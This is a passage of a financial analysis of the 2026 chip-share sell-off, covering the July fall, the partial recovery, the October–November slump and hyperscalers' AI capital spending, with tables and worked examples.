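Wolf Street, an American finance site, came closest to Llewellyn-Smith's view, though its article concerned South Korea rather than the whole AI trade. The full headline of *Korean KOSPI Crashes 10.8% Today, -34% in 25 Days* (2026) ended with "Consensual Hallucination Fades", meaning that the shares had risen because investors had agreed to believe in them. The same headline mentioned a 300% rise before the fall, so $100 invested at the start of that rise would still have been worth about $264.

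The table compares the main verdicts. The last column suggests a fair test for each.

| Date | Source | What had burst or fallen | Main evidence | Time horizon | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | MacroBusiness | The AI bubble | Chip shares down 16%; high volatility; crowding | Not stated | A new record for the chip index |
| Mid-July | Neuberger Berman | Chip shares, mostly through profit-taking | Large gains in the first half of the year | Not stated | Investors stay away after the profit-taking ends |
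| 19 July | Roque, in Axios | Chip shares, in a correction | Prices had reached extremes | Not stated | A much deeper fall that lasts |
| 24 July | BNP Paribas Asset Management | Share prices that weren't excessive | Prices near their usual multiple of forecast profit | Not stated | Profits far below forecasts |
| 28 July | Wolf Street | Korean shares | KOSPI down 34% in 25 days | Not stated | A new record for the KOSPI |
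| 29 July | 3DNews, from Bloomberg | An overcrowded trade | 42-point gap between baskets; momentum losses; volatility | Short, by implication | Chip shares keep falling after the crowd has left |
| 30 July | Llewellyn-Smith | A bubble in chips | Lower valuations; less borrowing; momentum collapse | Not stated | A new record for the chip index |

### Where the verdicts really conflict

The clearest disagreement is about whether chip shares were too expensive in June. Llewellyn-Smith thought they were in a bubble, while BNP Paribas found them only slightly more expensive than usual. MSCI's figures help explain how both could find evidence. Before the fall, much of the AI hardware and infrastructure business was trading near its highest price in five years relative to book value, which is roughly a company's assets minus its debts. Prices were much closer to normal relative to forecast profits,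 so the case that they were reasonable depended heavily on trusting those forecasts.

Commentators also disagreed about why investors sold. Neuberger Berman and MSCI stressed profit-taking and crowded positions, while Vlastelica, writing for Bloomberg, reported growing concern that heavy AI spending would not continue. Bloomberg's "overdone" column had given a rather different explanation four days earlier.

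"Done" and "overdone" are easier to reconcile. Bloomberg was arguing that investors had sold too much in the short run, while Llewellyn-Smith was arguing that the boom in chip shares was over. If the index had climbed from 10,500 to 12,500 in August and then stayed there for two years, anyone who bought on 29 July because the fall looked overdone would have made 19%. But Llewellyn-Smith could fairly have said that the bubble had ended in July, since those who bought at the June record would still have been down 15%.

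Bordoloi's forecast in Sify is compatible with both, because it was about how long companies would keep building data centres. Only a new record in chip shares would have clearly refuted Llewellyn-Smith's verdict, and he abandoned it long before the index approached one. In his 4 August article, *The bubble reflates* (2026), he advised readers to "never call a bubble top."

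## August and September: a partial recovery

The chip index reached its lowest close of the summer on 29 July, hours before MacroBusiness published its verdict that the bubble was done. The index ended September at 12,628.62, 21% above that low and about 11.6% above its end-of-July close. By then it had regained just over half of what it had lost since June but had not set a new record.

Both starting points come from press reports. Investors call a rise of 20% from a recent low a new bull market, and 财联社 reported Dow Jones' calculation that the chip index would enter one at 12,536.99. That implies a lowest close of 10,447.49, which is 28.6% below the record. According to 金融界's *半导体“单边牛”崩塌！费城半导体指数单月暴跌21%，AI开支狂潮面临信任危机* (2026), the index then gained 8.3% in the last two sessions of July, so it ended the month at about 11,315. The other approximate closes in the table are calculated from levels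 and percentage changes during the following session.

| Close on | Chip index | Below the record | Above the July low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 July | 10,447 | 28.6% | – |
| 31 July | about 11,315 | 22.7% | 8.3% |
| 3 August | about 11,430 | 21.9% | 9.4% |
| 5 August | about 12,000 | 18.0% | 14.9% |
| 12 August | 12,399 | 15.3% | 18.7% |
| 17 August | about 12,610 | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| 30 September | 12,629 | 13.7% | 20.9% |

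By 17 August, less than three weeks after its July low, the index had risen enough to count as a bull market. It made no net gain in the six weeks from then to the end of September. On both dates it was in a bull market measured from its July low, but still in a correction measured from its June high.

### Memory shares rose and fell the most

Memory-chip makers, which had fallen hardest in July, also had some of the largest gains. On 12 August SK Hynix's US-listed shares rose 9%, Sandisk's about 6% and Micron's about 5%, while Nvidia's rose 3% and AMD's 2%. Nvidia led at other times, including in early trading on 5 August, when it was up more than 4.5% and Micron was up about 3%.

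Memory shares remained fragile. Western Digital fell 20% during trading on 6 August, its largest such drop since March 2020, according to a headline alongside 每日经济新闻's market bulletin. Sandisk had dropped more than 10% after hours, despite beating revenue forecasts and planning to buy back $14 billion of its shares. On 18 August the chip index was down 4% early in the session, its largest fall since 29 July. At that point Sandisk was down 5.6% and Micron 4.5%, but Nvidia only 2%, according to 金融界's *费城半导体指数跌4% 创7月29日以来最大跌幅* (2026).

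In Seoul, the KOSPI was at about 6,300 by 4 August, 11% above its 29 July close but still about a third below its June peak. A headline alongside 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数涨幅扩大至6%，报12117.6点* (2026) linked the fall to President Lee Jae-myung's approval rating, which had been close to 70% when the index was near 9,000 and was now below 50%.

The broader American market had much less to recover than chip shares did. In July the Nasdaq lost 3.2% and the S&P 500 only 0.13%, while the Dow gained 0.32%, according to 中金在线's *美股三大指数集体收涨 苹果股价跌超7% 亚马逊大涨超15%* (2026). The Dow and the S&P 500 both set closing records on 4 August, according to a headline alongside 每日经济新闻's *费城半导体指数低开高走涨超1.3%* (2026).

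### Evidence that customers were still buying

Company results gave investors their clearest reason to return. Microsoft had set off the rebound on 30 July partly by forecasting positive free cash flow for its new financial year, even though its quarterly capital spending had risen 70%. 第一财经's *美股暴力反弹，微软“救市”半导体，闪迪大涨26%，亚马逊盘后涨近9%* (2026) explained that this eased worries about AI spending and was good news for Microsoft's chip suppliers. Microsoft can keep ordering chips if it expects to have cash left over. Amazon's shares rose 15% on 31 July, after its cloud business grew faster than analysts had forecast.

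Apple's results reflected a shortage of memory chips, which was bad for Apple but encouraging for memory makers. The company had raised Mac and iPad prices because of the shortage, which its chief executive, Tim Cook, had recently called a once-in-a-century supply crisis. Investors who had sold Samsung and SK Hynix because they feared a glut now had evidence that a very large buyer still couldn't get enough chips, but they learned little about supply in 2027 or 2028, when new factories might open.

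More results came on 11 August from CoreWeave, which rents out computing power; Supermicro, which builds servers; and Lumentum, which makes optical parts that connect servers. Dan Kemp, founder of the advisory firm Portfolio Thinking, told 财联社 that such companies give a more complete picture of demand for AI chips because they assemble, install and connect them.

Kemp nevertheless did not see enough spending by consumers and businesses to justify commitments as large as CoreWeave's. The company had raised its planned capital spending for the year from $31–35 billion to $35–39 billion, but its revenue forecast by much less. Its adjusted operating profit for the quarter was $128 million, only 20 cents for every dollar of its $640 million net interest bill.

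Kemp also doubted that all reported orders would become sales. Supermicro reported more than $60 billion of new orders in the June quarter, but customers can cancel or postpone orders, so he argued that investors should treat a backlog as a range of possible outcomes. For example, if there is a 60% chance that customers take all $60 billion and a 40% chance that they take half, the expected sales are $48 billion. Nobody knows the actual probabilities, and customers would be more likely to cancel or postpone in the conditions that worried investors in July.

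Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Management, read the same results more favourably. He thought they showed AI investment broadening as well as growing, since Lumentum's sales depended on the equipment around the chips. But he did not expect every chip company to benefit equally, and named Nvidia, Broadcom and the optical-network supplier Coherent as the strongest.

These results support the view that the July fall had gone too far in the short run. They are weaker evidence about whether the June prices were justified, because investors in July had been worried about later years, and they could learn little about those years from a good quarter or a large backlog.

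### A troubled fund finds a buyer

Some of the pressure to sell also ended. Situational Awareness, a hedge fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, had invested heavily in companies linked to the AI boom, including Sandisk, whose shares rose 858% in the first half of the year and then lost almost half their value in July. As the fund's holdings fell in value, margin calls forced it to sell billions of dollars of technology shares.

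Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, then bought a large part of those holdings. The Hong Kong newspaper 信報 reported in *美股走勢丨道指收市漲276點 納指升1%* that the purchase eased fears of further sales.

One large purchase can calm a market even though the number of shares stays the same. Suppose a fund must sell $3 billion of shares but can sell only about $300 million a day without pushing the price down sharply, so the sale would take about ten days. Traders who know this will sell before the fund does, and anyone who wants the shares has a reason to wait. If a single buyer takes all $3 billion, traders no longer have those reasons to sell early or wait, because the new owner may sell later but can choose when.

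Calvin Yeoh, who manages the Merlion Fund at Blue Edge Advisors, thought that few forced sellers remained. Situational Awareness had been one source of the selling in previous weeks, and brokers had already closed out the positions of many small investors in South Korea. Yeoh stressed that the end of most sales by indebted investors did not amount to a market revival.

The end of forced selling probably did more to stop the fall than to produce the rise. On 31 July, as investors traded on the news about Citadel, the chip index gave up a gain of more than 5% and closed almost unchanged, while Micron fell 5.9%. The index's next large rise came the following Tuesday, when it was up 6% by late morning.

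### Record purchases of chip funds

Lower prices attracted small investors. In the last week of July they put a record $12 billion into exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that hold chip shares, according to 金融界. Eric Balchunas, an ETF analyst, noted that chip funds took in a quarter of the money going into all ETFs over five days, although they held only 1% of ETF assets.

Investors who bought an ordinary chip-index fund that week and held it until the end of September made about 9% to 21%, depending on the day they bought. But some of the most popular choices were riskier, including a fund of memory shares and one that aimed for three times the daily move of chip shares.

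A triple fund can lose money even if the index ends where it started. When the index falls 4% one day and recovers by rising 4.17% the next, the fund falls 12% and then rises 12.5%, ending 1% lower. Such losses add up quickly in a turbulent market, and the chip index had moved by at least 4% on nearly half of July's trading days. But in a steady rise, the fund gains more than three times as much as the index. Like the leveraged Korean funds, the triple fund probably also made the rebound steeper.

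Charles Lemonides, chief investment officer of the fund manager Valueworks, would not have been surprised by a strong rebound in chip shares, but he doubted that they would lead the next stage of the bull market. Chipmakers' profit margins were far above their historical norm, and he thought the recent growth in their profits could not last.

### Inflation and interest rates

Better inflation news helped shares of all kinds. An inflation measure for June had cooled, and US consumer prices for July, published on 12 August, were roughly in line with forecasts. By 31 July, futures prices implied a 65% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates in September, down from 82% a week earlier (樊, 2026, *美股V型反转亚马逊暴涨15%，美光闪迪跳水半导体指数创18年最差月份，中东阴云密布原油冲高*). A fall of about 6% in oil prices on 4 August, the day the chip index jumped 6%, may have further reduced worries about inflation.

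But this explains only part of the recovery. The yield on 30-year US government bonds reached 5.25% on 31 July, the highest since 2007, so long-term borrowing became more expensive while chip shares recovered. Chip shares also rose about five times as much as the S&P 500 on 30 July. Volatile shares usually move more than the market, but that gap is too large for interest rates to explain, especially on a day when Microsoft had reassured investors about spending.

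### The Nasdaq's rebound in the summer of 2000

Large rallies often occur during a much longer fall. The Nasdaq, the index at the centre of the dot-com bubble, closed at a record of about 5,049 on 10 March 2000. By 23 May it had fallen 37%, to about 3,165. It then climbed 35% in eight weeks, to about 4,275 on 17 July. By then, someone who had declared the bubble over in May might have looked foolish.

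| | Nasdaq, 2000 | Chip index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Record close | 5,049 (10 March) | 14,635 (22 June) |
| Low after the first fall | 3,165 (23 May) | 10,447 (29 July) |
| Size of the first fall | 37% | 29% |
| Level after the rebound | 4,275 (17 July) | 12,629 (30 September) |
| Rise from the low | 35% | 21% |
| Share of the loss regained | 59% | 52% |
| Still below the record | 15% | 14% |

The Nasdaq ended 2000 at about 2,471 and kept falling until October 2002, when it closed at about 1,114. An investor who bought at the July 2000 level, reassured by the recovery, had lost 74% by then. The index did not close above its March 2000 record until 2015.

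A rebound of this size cannot show that a bubble has survived, or that there wasn't one, because the dot-com bubble had a bigger rebound on its way down. But the similarity between the two columns does not mean the chip index will fall again. After each of its earlier bear markets in the past ten years, the index also regained half its loss and then went on to set new records.

Volatility is part of the reason. Suppose an index moves up or down at random by about 3% on a typical day. Over the 44 sessions between 29 July and the end of September, its typical total move would be about 3% × √44, or 20%. A rise of 21% would therefore be unremarkable, even without new information about AI. Measuring from the lowest close also makes the rise look more impressive, because every later close is higher by definition. The 3% is an assumption, and if the market was calmer in September, volatility would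 explain somewhat less of the recovery.

A rebound is also hard to interpret because nobody can see how much of a price is justified by future profits. A chip share that followed the index would have gone from $200 in June to $143 in late July and $173 at the end of September, and those prices are consistent with either a bubble or no bubble. If the share's future profits were worth $130 all along, the bubble in its price shrank from $70 to $13 and then grew to $43. If they were worth $200 all along, there was never a bubble, and the share was too cheap in July and still cheap in September.

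### How the July verdicts looked on 30 September

The view that the sell-off was "overdone" held up in the short term. The chip index ended September about 14% above its close on 28 July, the last before 3DNews relayed Bloomberg's argument. Nearly all of the gain came by mid-August, which is more consistent with an argument about a temporary rush to sell than with one about years of growth to come.

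The partial recovery neither confirmed nor refuted "It's done". The headline was poor trading advice over two months, because anyone who sold chip shares on it missed a rise of up to 21%. As a claim that the June record marked the end of the boom, it had not been disproved, because the index needed to rise another 16% to set a new record. The index would have had to fall another 30% to meet Greenwood and colleagues' definition of a crash. Llewellyn-Smith withdrew the verdict on 4 August without waiting for a new record or a crash, when the index had last closed 22% below its record and was still in a bear market.

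## October to 4 December: a second, longer fall in chip shares

Between the end of September and 20 November the chip index lost a third of its value, leaving it well below its July low and more than 40% below its June record. By 4 December it had regained part of that loss. The Dow, the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq each fell more than 10% from their peaks this time, whereas the wider American market had barely fallen in July.

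| Close on | Chip index | Below the record | Gain since the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September | 12,628.62 | 13.7% | 78% |
| 30 October | 10,688.80 | 27.0% | 51% |
| 13 November | 10,146.32 | 30.7% | 43% |
| 20 November | 8,408.59 | 42.5% | 19% |
| 23 November | 9,588.05 | 34.5% | 35% |
| 24 November | 8,832.50 | 39.6% | 25% |
| 27 November | 9,186.71 | 37.2% | 30% |
| 30 November | 9,438.71 | 35.5% | 33% |
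| 3 December | 10,002.29 | 31.7% | 41% |
| 4 December | 9,362.48 | 36.0% | 32% |

The closes on 20 and 23 November are calculated. *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw* (Ehsan, 2026) gives the close on 24 November and the index's point moves on 23 and 24 November, from which the two earlier closes can be worked out.

The index fell 15.36% in October and 11.70% in November, a combined loss of 25.26%. It had not lost more than 10% in two consecutive months since the autumn of 2008, when it fell by 13%, 22% and 17% in three successive months. Ehsan notes that earlier pairs of such losses came in 2000, 2002 and 2004. The 2026 pair depended on the month ending when it did. A close of 9,619.92 on 30 November would have kept that month's loss to 10%, and the index closed above that level, at 9,883.19, on 1 December.

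### Eight losing sessions in October

The S&P 500 set a record on 6 October, and Nvidia's shares reached an all-time high of $239.24 that month, but the chip index never returned to its June peak.

The chip index then fell for eight sessions in a row, ending with a 3.8% loss on Friday 16 October. This was its longest losing streak since 2008, according to Ehsan (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell 8 Days in a Row*. The iShares Semiconductor ETF (SOXX), a fund that tracks a similar index, lost about 16% over the eight sessions.

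On the last day of the streak, AMD, Intel, Micron and Marvell each fell 5.5% to 6%, and the equipment makers KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials fell about 5%. Chip designers, memory makers and equipment makers have different products and rivals, but they all depend on data-centre spending for much of their sales. Ehsan reasonably took the breadth of the losses as a sign that investors doubted that spending.

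Equipment makers are especially exposed to a slowdown, because chipmakers can quickly postpone new factories when their customers slow orders. Sebastian Raedler, an analyst at Bank of America, said that forecasts of hyperscalers' capital spending had tripled since early 2025, to $1 trillion. He warned that most big past investment cycles had "ended in disappointment", even when the technology did well.

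Nvidia's shares fell only 1.4% on 16 October. Investors still treated it as the safest chip company, as they had in July, when memory shares fell much further than Nvidia's.

The selling was also fairly calm. The VIX, an index of how much movement investors expect in the S&P 500, was 16.46 on 15 October, and readings above 20 usually indicate nervousness. On 22 October the S&P 500 had its worst day since July, but it lost only 1.2%. Most American shares rose that day and the Dow edged up, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026), an Associated Press report. Up to this point, losses were concentrated in technology, as they had been in July.

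### What higher bond yields do to chip shares

Reports in October blamed the fall on oil prices and interest rates as well as doubts about AI. American crude oil reached $101.91 a barrel on 14 October during the war with Iran. Expensive oil adds to inflation, which made a Federal Reserve rate rise more likely. The yield on 10-year US government bonds was 5.10% on 15 October.

A bond yield is the annual return that a buyer gets by holding the bond until it is repaid. Shares are riskier than government bonds, so investors expect a higher return from them. When the bond yield rises, they usually demand more from shares too, and the only way to get more from the same future profits is to pay less for them today. A profit of C that arrives in n years is worth

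C / (1 + r)ⁿ

today, where r is the yearly return that investors demand. The table shows what happens to a $100 profit when r rises from 8% to 9%.

| $100 of profit arriving in | Value today at 8% | Value today at 9% | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $92.59 | $91.74 | −0.9% |
| 10 years | $46.32 | $42.24 | −8.8% |
| 20 years | $21.45 | $17.84 | −16.8% |

The extra percentage point applies once to next year's profit and twenty times to the profit that is twenty years away. When yields rise, shares that are expensive because investors expect decades of growth therefore lose the most value, while shares in a grocer that earns about the same every year lose less.

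Higher rates also make data centres more expensive to finance. Each extra percentage point adds $100 million a year to the interest on a $10 billion loan, so some projects are no longer worth building and the chips for them go unsold. The Associated Press stressed this link in October, reporting worries that high interest rates threatened the AI boom itself.

However, yields can't explain most of the fall in chip shares that followed, because they hardly changed. The 10-year yield was 5.10% on 15 October, 4.84% on 5 November, 5.05% on 19 November and 5.02% on 4 December. The highest and lowest of these readings differ by about a quarter of a percentage point. A rise of that size in the discount rate, r, would take only 4.5% off the value of a profit twenty years away.

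Yields also fell on the worst days for chip shares, including 5 and 20 November, as investors sold shares and bought government bonds. If rising yields had caused those losses, bond prices would have fallen too. High rates probably made investors less willing to pay for distant profits throughout the autumn, but they did not set off the largest falls.

American crude had also fallen by then, settling at $83.15 on 4 December, 18% below its mid-October level. Two of the pressures that analysts had blamed in October had therefore eased or stopped growing, yet chip shares were lower than at the end of that month. Doubts about AI itself are thus the likelier reason for the further decline.

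### 5 November: voters and data centres

The chip index lost 12.25% on Thursday 5 November, its worst day of the year. AMD fell 17.3% and Nvidia 9.3% (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*). The S&P 500 lost 4.4%, its largest one-day fall since April 2025, when President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world.

Most reports blamed the sell-off on the midterm elections two days earlier, in which Democrats won control of Congress. KIRO 7's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026), an Associated Press report, described growing worries about temporary bans on new data centres. CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* gave the same explanation. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures on slowing data-centre construction, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally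 in 44 years lasted just one day*.

A ban on new data centres would hurt chipmakers more than the companies that own the existing ones. Suppose a hyperscaler has 100 data centres, plans to build 20 more next year and buys chips only for new sites. If bans stop half of the new sites, its chip orders fall by 50%, but it still ends the year with 110 data centres instead of 120, or 8% fewer than planned. It might also charge customers more, because computing power would be scarcer. Share prices fitted this pattern on 5 November, when Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Alphabet lost between 2% and 4%, far less than their suppliers.

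The timing fits less well. Investors knew the main results on Wednesday, when the Dow rose 3%, its best performance after a midterm election in 44 years. Vistra, which generates electricity, did fall 14% that day, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13%. But Nvidia fell only 3%, and some of the biggest technology companies rose.

Before New York opened on Thursday, Asian markets had also fallen, with the KOSPI down 5.28% after more trading halts, and some technology companies had reported weak results. Qualcomm lost 11.2% and the chip designer Arm 11%. The election gave investors a new reason to doubt that building would continue at the planned pace, and the Asian losses and weak results probably helped turn that doubt into a rush to sell.

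The American economy was not an obvious cause, since new claims for unemployment benefits had fallen and productivity had grown faster than economists expected. The VIX nevertheless rose by more than 65% in one day, to 27.45, ending the calm of October.

### 20 November: trouble at Nvidia

The next large fall came on Friday 20 November, when the chip index lost 10.73%, taking its loss for the week to about 17%. Nvidia dropped 14.01% to $125.53, little more than half its October high, and AMD, Micron and Broadcom each lost more than 10%.

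Nvidia also had its own problems. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks plunge as AI rout deepens* (2026) tied Friday's drop to reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission was examining the company's accounting. 财联社 instead emphasised growing concern about Nvidia's future after Jensen Huang, its co-founder and chief executive, left.

Investors sold AMD, memory makers and energy suppliers as well as Nvidia, which suggests they were worried about the demand that all these companies share. Problems with Nvidia's books or leadership do not explain these wider losses. If those were the only problems, AMD should have gained some of Nvidia's customers. Troise and Veiga (2026), in *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued*, reported fears that AI companies' market values and heavy spending were unjustified, and said the election results had made these fears worse.

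Investors had also hoped that Anthropic's stock market listing would revive enthusiasm for AI. Its shares rose strongly on their first day of trading, Thursday 19 November, but the S&P 500 fell 2% that day. On Friday Anthropic's shares fell to around $89, losing much of their first-day gain, and the following week they briefly fell below their offering price.

Interest rates added to the worry. Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Federal Reserve, said on Friday that she would consider raising rates at consecutive meetings. But the 10-year yield dropped below 5% during the day, so bond investors evidently paid more attention to the fall in shares than to her remark.

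### Jensen Huang's return

Chip shares then had one of their best days on record. On Monday 23 November Nvidia's board reinstated Huang, who had resigned less than two weeks earlier, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Brief Exit* (2026). The chip index rose 14.03%.

According to the Associated Press report *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026), Huang had left after admitting to an affair with a Chinese businesswoman suspected of being a spy. The Justice Department had not concluded whether she was one. It was separately investigating possible export violations at the Singapore cloud company where she had been an executive. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, ran the company in Huang's absence.

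Huang offered to come back, but the board at first refused. Nvidia staff, investors and others in Silicon Valley, including Elon Musk, signed a petition for his return, and Trump also publicly called for his return. The board then voted unanimously to reinstate him (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Trump claimed credit for the decision and said his attorney general had confirmed the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. Congressional investigations continued.

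Nvidia's shares opened on Monday at $165.57, almost a third above Friday's close. Nvidia makes up about 6% of the SOXX fund, so a gain of that size would add about two percentage points to the fund. Most of SOXX's 13.63% rise therefore came from other chip companies, none of which had a new chief executive.

Investors may have seen Huang's absence as a danger to the whole AI business, since Nvidia partners with and invests in many of its customers. It seems at least as likely that they had sold so heavily in the previous week that any good news would have set off buying. Andrew Slimmon, a portfolio manager at Morgan Stanley Investment Management, said that "fast money" had cut its technology holdings so much that it might have to buy back in as prices rose. A fund that has sold its chip shares, or bet against them, falls behind its rivals when the shares jump and may buy for that reason alone,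 which is the opposite of the forced selling in July.

On Tuesday 24 November the index fell 7.88%, giving back about 64% of Monday's gain. Daily records since May 1994 include only two other cases in which the index rose at least 10% and then fell at least 7% the next session. One was in March 2020, during the pandemic crash, and the other was in April 2025, after Trump paused most of his new tariffs. Three cases are far too few to base a prediction on, but all of them came at times of panic, when prices moved much faster than estimates of future profits could have changed.

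No single piece of news explains Tuesday's fall, much of which probably just reversed Monday's relief rally. Analog Devices fell 17.37% despite record results, because it expected its gross margin, the share of sales left after production costs, to shrink to about 74%. Micron fell 11.01% and Nvidia only 5.86%. A report that the United States might soon raise tariffs on more than a dozen economies came later and may have hurt Asian shares on Wednesday, when Taiwan's main index fell 4.80%.

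### A different group of losers in November

In October the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, which has a large holding in Nvidia, lost 14.21%, less than the 17.08% lost by SOXX, which holds much less Nvidia. In November VanEck's fund had the larger loss, 14.02% against 12.25% for SOXX.

Nvidia fell 25.45% in November, its worst month since April 2022, and Marvell fell 26.21%. Broadcom, which also sells AI chips, lost only 0.55%. Investors who had moved into Nvidia for safety during the earlier falls therefore took some of the heaviest losses. In July, optimists could point out that Nvidia, the company at the centre of the boom, was holding up well. Its November fall was partly due to factors specific to the company, but it also removed the main exception to the decline in AI chip shares.

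### Past the 40% line

The chip index closed at about 8,409 on 20 November, 42.5% below its June record. A 40% fall, which would have put the index at 8,780.83, was enough to meet the definition of a crash that Greenwood and colleagues used. The November close came about five months after the peak, well within their two-year limit.

This was almost certainly the lowest close of the autumn. The index nearly reached the line again on 24 November, closing 0.6% above it. It would have had to fall another 4.8% the next day to set a new low, but the Nasdaq lost only 0.6% that day after recovering most of its early losses.

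The index closed 9% above the line on the following Monday and was still about 7% above it on 4 December. The rule requires only that the fall reach 40%, so a quick rebound does not undo the result. But month-end prices alone show a fall of about 34% between June and November, which is not a crash under the rule. The result depends on one Friday's prices at the end of a panicky week. A chip index 36% below its record has also lost nearly as much as one 42% below it, so it would be a mistake to treat 20 November as the day when the nature of the decline changed.

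### How far the fall spread

Indexes with less exposure to AI hardware lost less. The Nasdaq 100, which holds large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange, fell more than the broader indexes.

| | 5 November | 20 November | Week to 20 November | Below its peak on 20 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip index | −12.3% | −10.7% | −17.1% | 42.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −6.4% | −5.6% | −10.4% | 20% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −5.5% | −5.3% | −10.0% | about 18% |
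| S&P 500 | −4.4% | −3.7% | −8.6% | about 12% |
| Dow | −3.4% | −1.9% | −8.0% | more than 10% |

The chip index peaked in June, while the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq set records in October. 财联社 reported that the Nasdaq 100 had entered a bear market on 20 November. Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026), citing the news agency UPI, reported that it did so only briefly. Either way, the Nasdaq 100 was at the bear-market threshold five months after the chip index first closed at its record.

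On one day in October, large technology companies pulled the S&P 500 down even though most shares rose. By 19 November, the selling had spread across the market. More than 90% of the shares in the S&P 500 fell that day, and the Dow lost slightly more than the S&P 500, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). On 20 November, ten of the S&P 500's eleven sectors fell, and the VIX briefly passed 40 for the first time since April 2025.

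That week, the fall in AI shares became a stock market correction, but corrections often go no further. Christopher Larkin of the broker E*Trade counted 15 earlier ones since 1983, five of which turned into bear markets.

The wider market also recovered faster. The S&P 500 gained 1.61% on 27 November and was back above 7,298 by then. But Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) reported that the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq were heading for their worst November since 2008. Reuters blamed the prospect of tougher AI regulation after the election and expectations that interest rates would stay high.

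Chip shares were still well ahead of the broader market for the year. On 20 November the S&P 500 was 0.9% above its level at the end of 2025, the Dow was up 0.2% and the Nasdaq was down 2.7%. These figures use the year-end levels implied by ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026). Even on its worst day, the chip index was up 19% for the year. It fell much further than the other indexes because it had risen much more beforehand.

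### The first week of December

The chip index rose 4.7% on 1 December, fell 2.6% on the 2nd and rose 3.9% on the 3rd, when it closed at 10,002.29, its first close above 10,000 since 13 November. On Friday 4 December it fell 6.40% to 9,362.48, according to *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026). It still ended the week 1.9% higher.

Friday's fall followed a report that OpenAI's revenue was behind its internal target. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.81% in New York after news that it would file its quarterly report late. CoreWeave also fell sharply.

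This time the losses were mostly in technology. The S&P 500 fell 1.47%, although an hour before the close more of its shares were up than down. If chip companies still made up about a fifth of the index, as they had in July, a 6.4% drop in their shares would by itself take about 1.3% off the index.

The losses came despite lower bond yields, so on that day, at least, investors in AI companies cared more about customers' payments than about interest rates. American employers had cut 6,000 more jobs than they added in November, although economists had expected solid growth. Traders then expected two further rate rises in 2027 instead of three, but still thought a rise the following week almost certain, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The 10-year yield fell from 5.08% to 5.02%.

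At the close on Friday 4 December, the chip index was 36% below its June record and 32% above its level at the end of 2025. It would have to rise 56% to return to that record. Someone who had bought at the lowest close in July, when the index was nearly 29% below the record, would have lost about 10%.

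## What happened to AI spending and revenue while the shares fell

AI spending kept rising while chip shares fell. In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's capital spending was 114% higher than a year earlier and Meta's was 80% higher. Neither company had cut its spending forecast for the year by late October. Google's cloud revenue doubled, but OpenAI's revenue stopped growing in the autumn.

### What the hyperscalers spent and planned

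The table shows capital spending in billions of dollars. Meta's figures up to July come from its second-quarter results release (Meta, 2026), and its October figures come from *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). Alphabet's quarterly spending comes from *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), and its July forecast comes from S&P Global (2026).

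| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Spent, January to March | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Spent, April to June | 44.9 | 31.1 |
| Spent, July to September | 51.4 | 34.9 |
| 2026 forecast before the July results | 180–190 | 125–145 |
| 2026 forecast in late July | 195–205 | 130–145 |
| 2026 forecast in late October | 195–205 | 135–145 |
| Still to spend, October to December | 63–73 | 49–59 |

Alphabet raised its spending forecast by $15 billion in July. Anat Ashkenazi, its chief financial officer, said this was mainly because new capacity was arriving faster, according to an article on the trading platform Webull. Some of the extra spending may therefore have been brought forward from 2027. But Ashkenazi expected spending to "increase significantly" in 2027 as well.

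Meta raised the bottom of its spending forecast in both July and October, as it became surer that it would spend heavily, but it kept the top at $145 billion.

Amazon and Microsoft seem to have kept to their plans as well. In late October, Fitzgerald's running count of the four companies' plans stood at $720–740 billion. Subtracting Alphabet's and Meta's plans leaves $390 billion, the amount Amazon ($200 billion) and Microsoft ($190 billion) had planned in the spring. The four had planned $695–725 billion in April, so their combined plans rose slightly while chip shares lost more than a quarter of their value.

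These forecasts depend on much higher spending in the fourth quarter. To reach even the bottom of its range, Alphabet must spend 23% more than in the third quarter, and Meta 41% more. A late building or a missing delivery could cause a shortfall even if demand hasn't changed. The companies won't report fourth-quarter results until early 2027, so investors can't yet see whether the companies slowed their orders in November, when chip shares fell furthest.

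Alphabet, at least, would find it hard to stop spending quickly. Its October filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some extending past 2031 (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*). The total is more than five times its planned capital spending for 2026. Companies with obligations this large may keep spending for some time after they lose confidence, as the British railway companies did in the 1840s.

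### Slower growth in 2027

Analysts expected spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $404 billion in 2025 to $790 billion in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to Melissa Otto of S&P Global.

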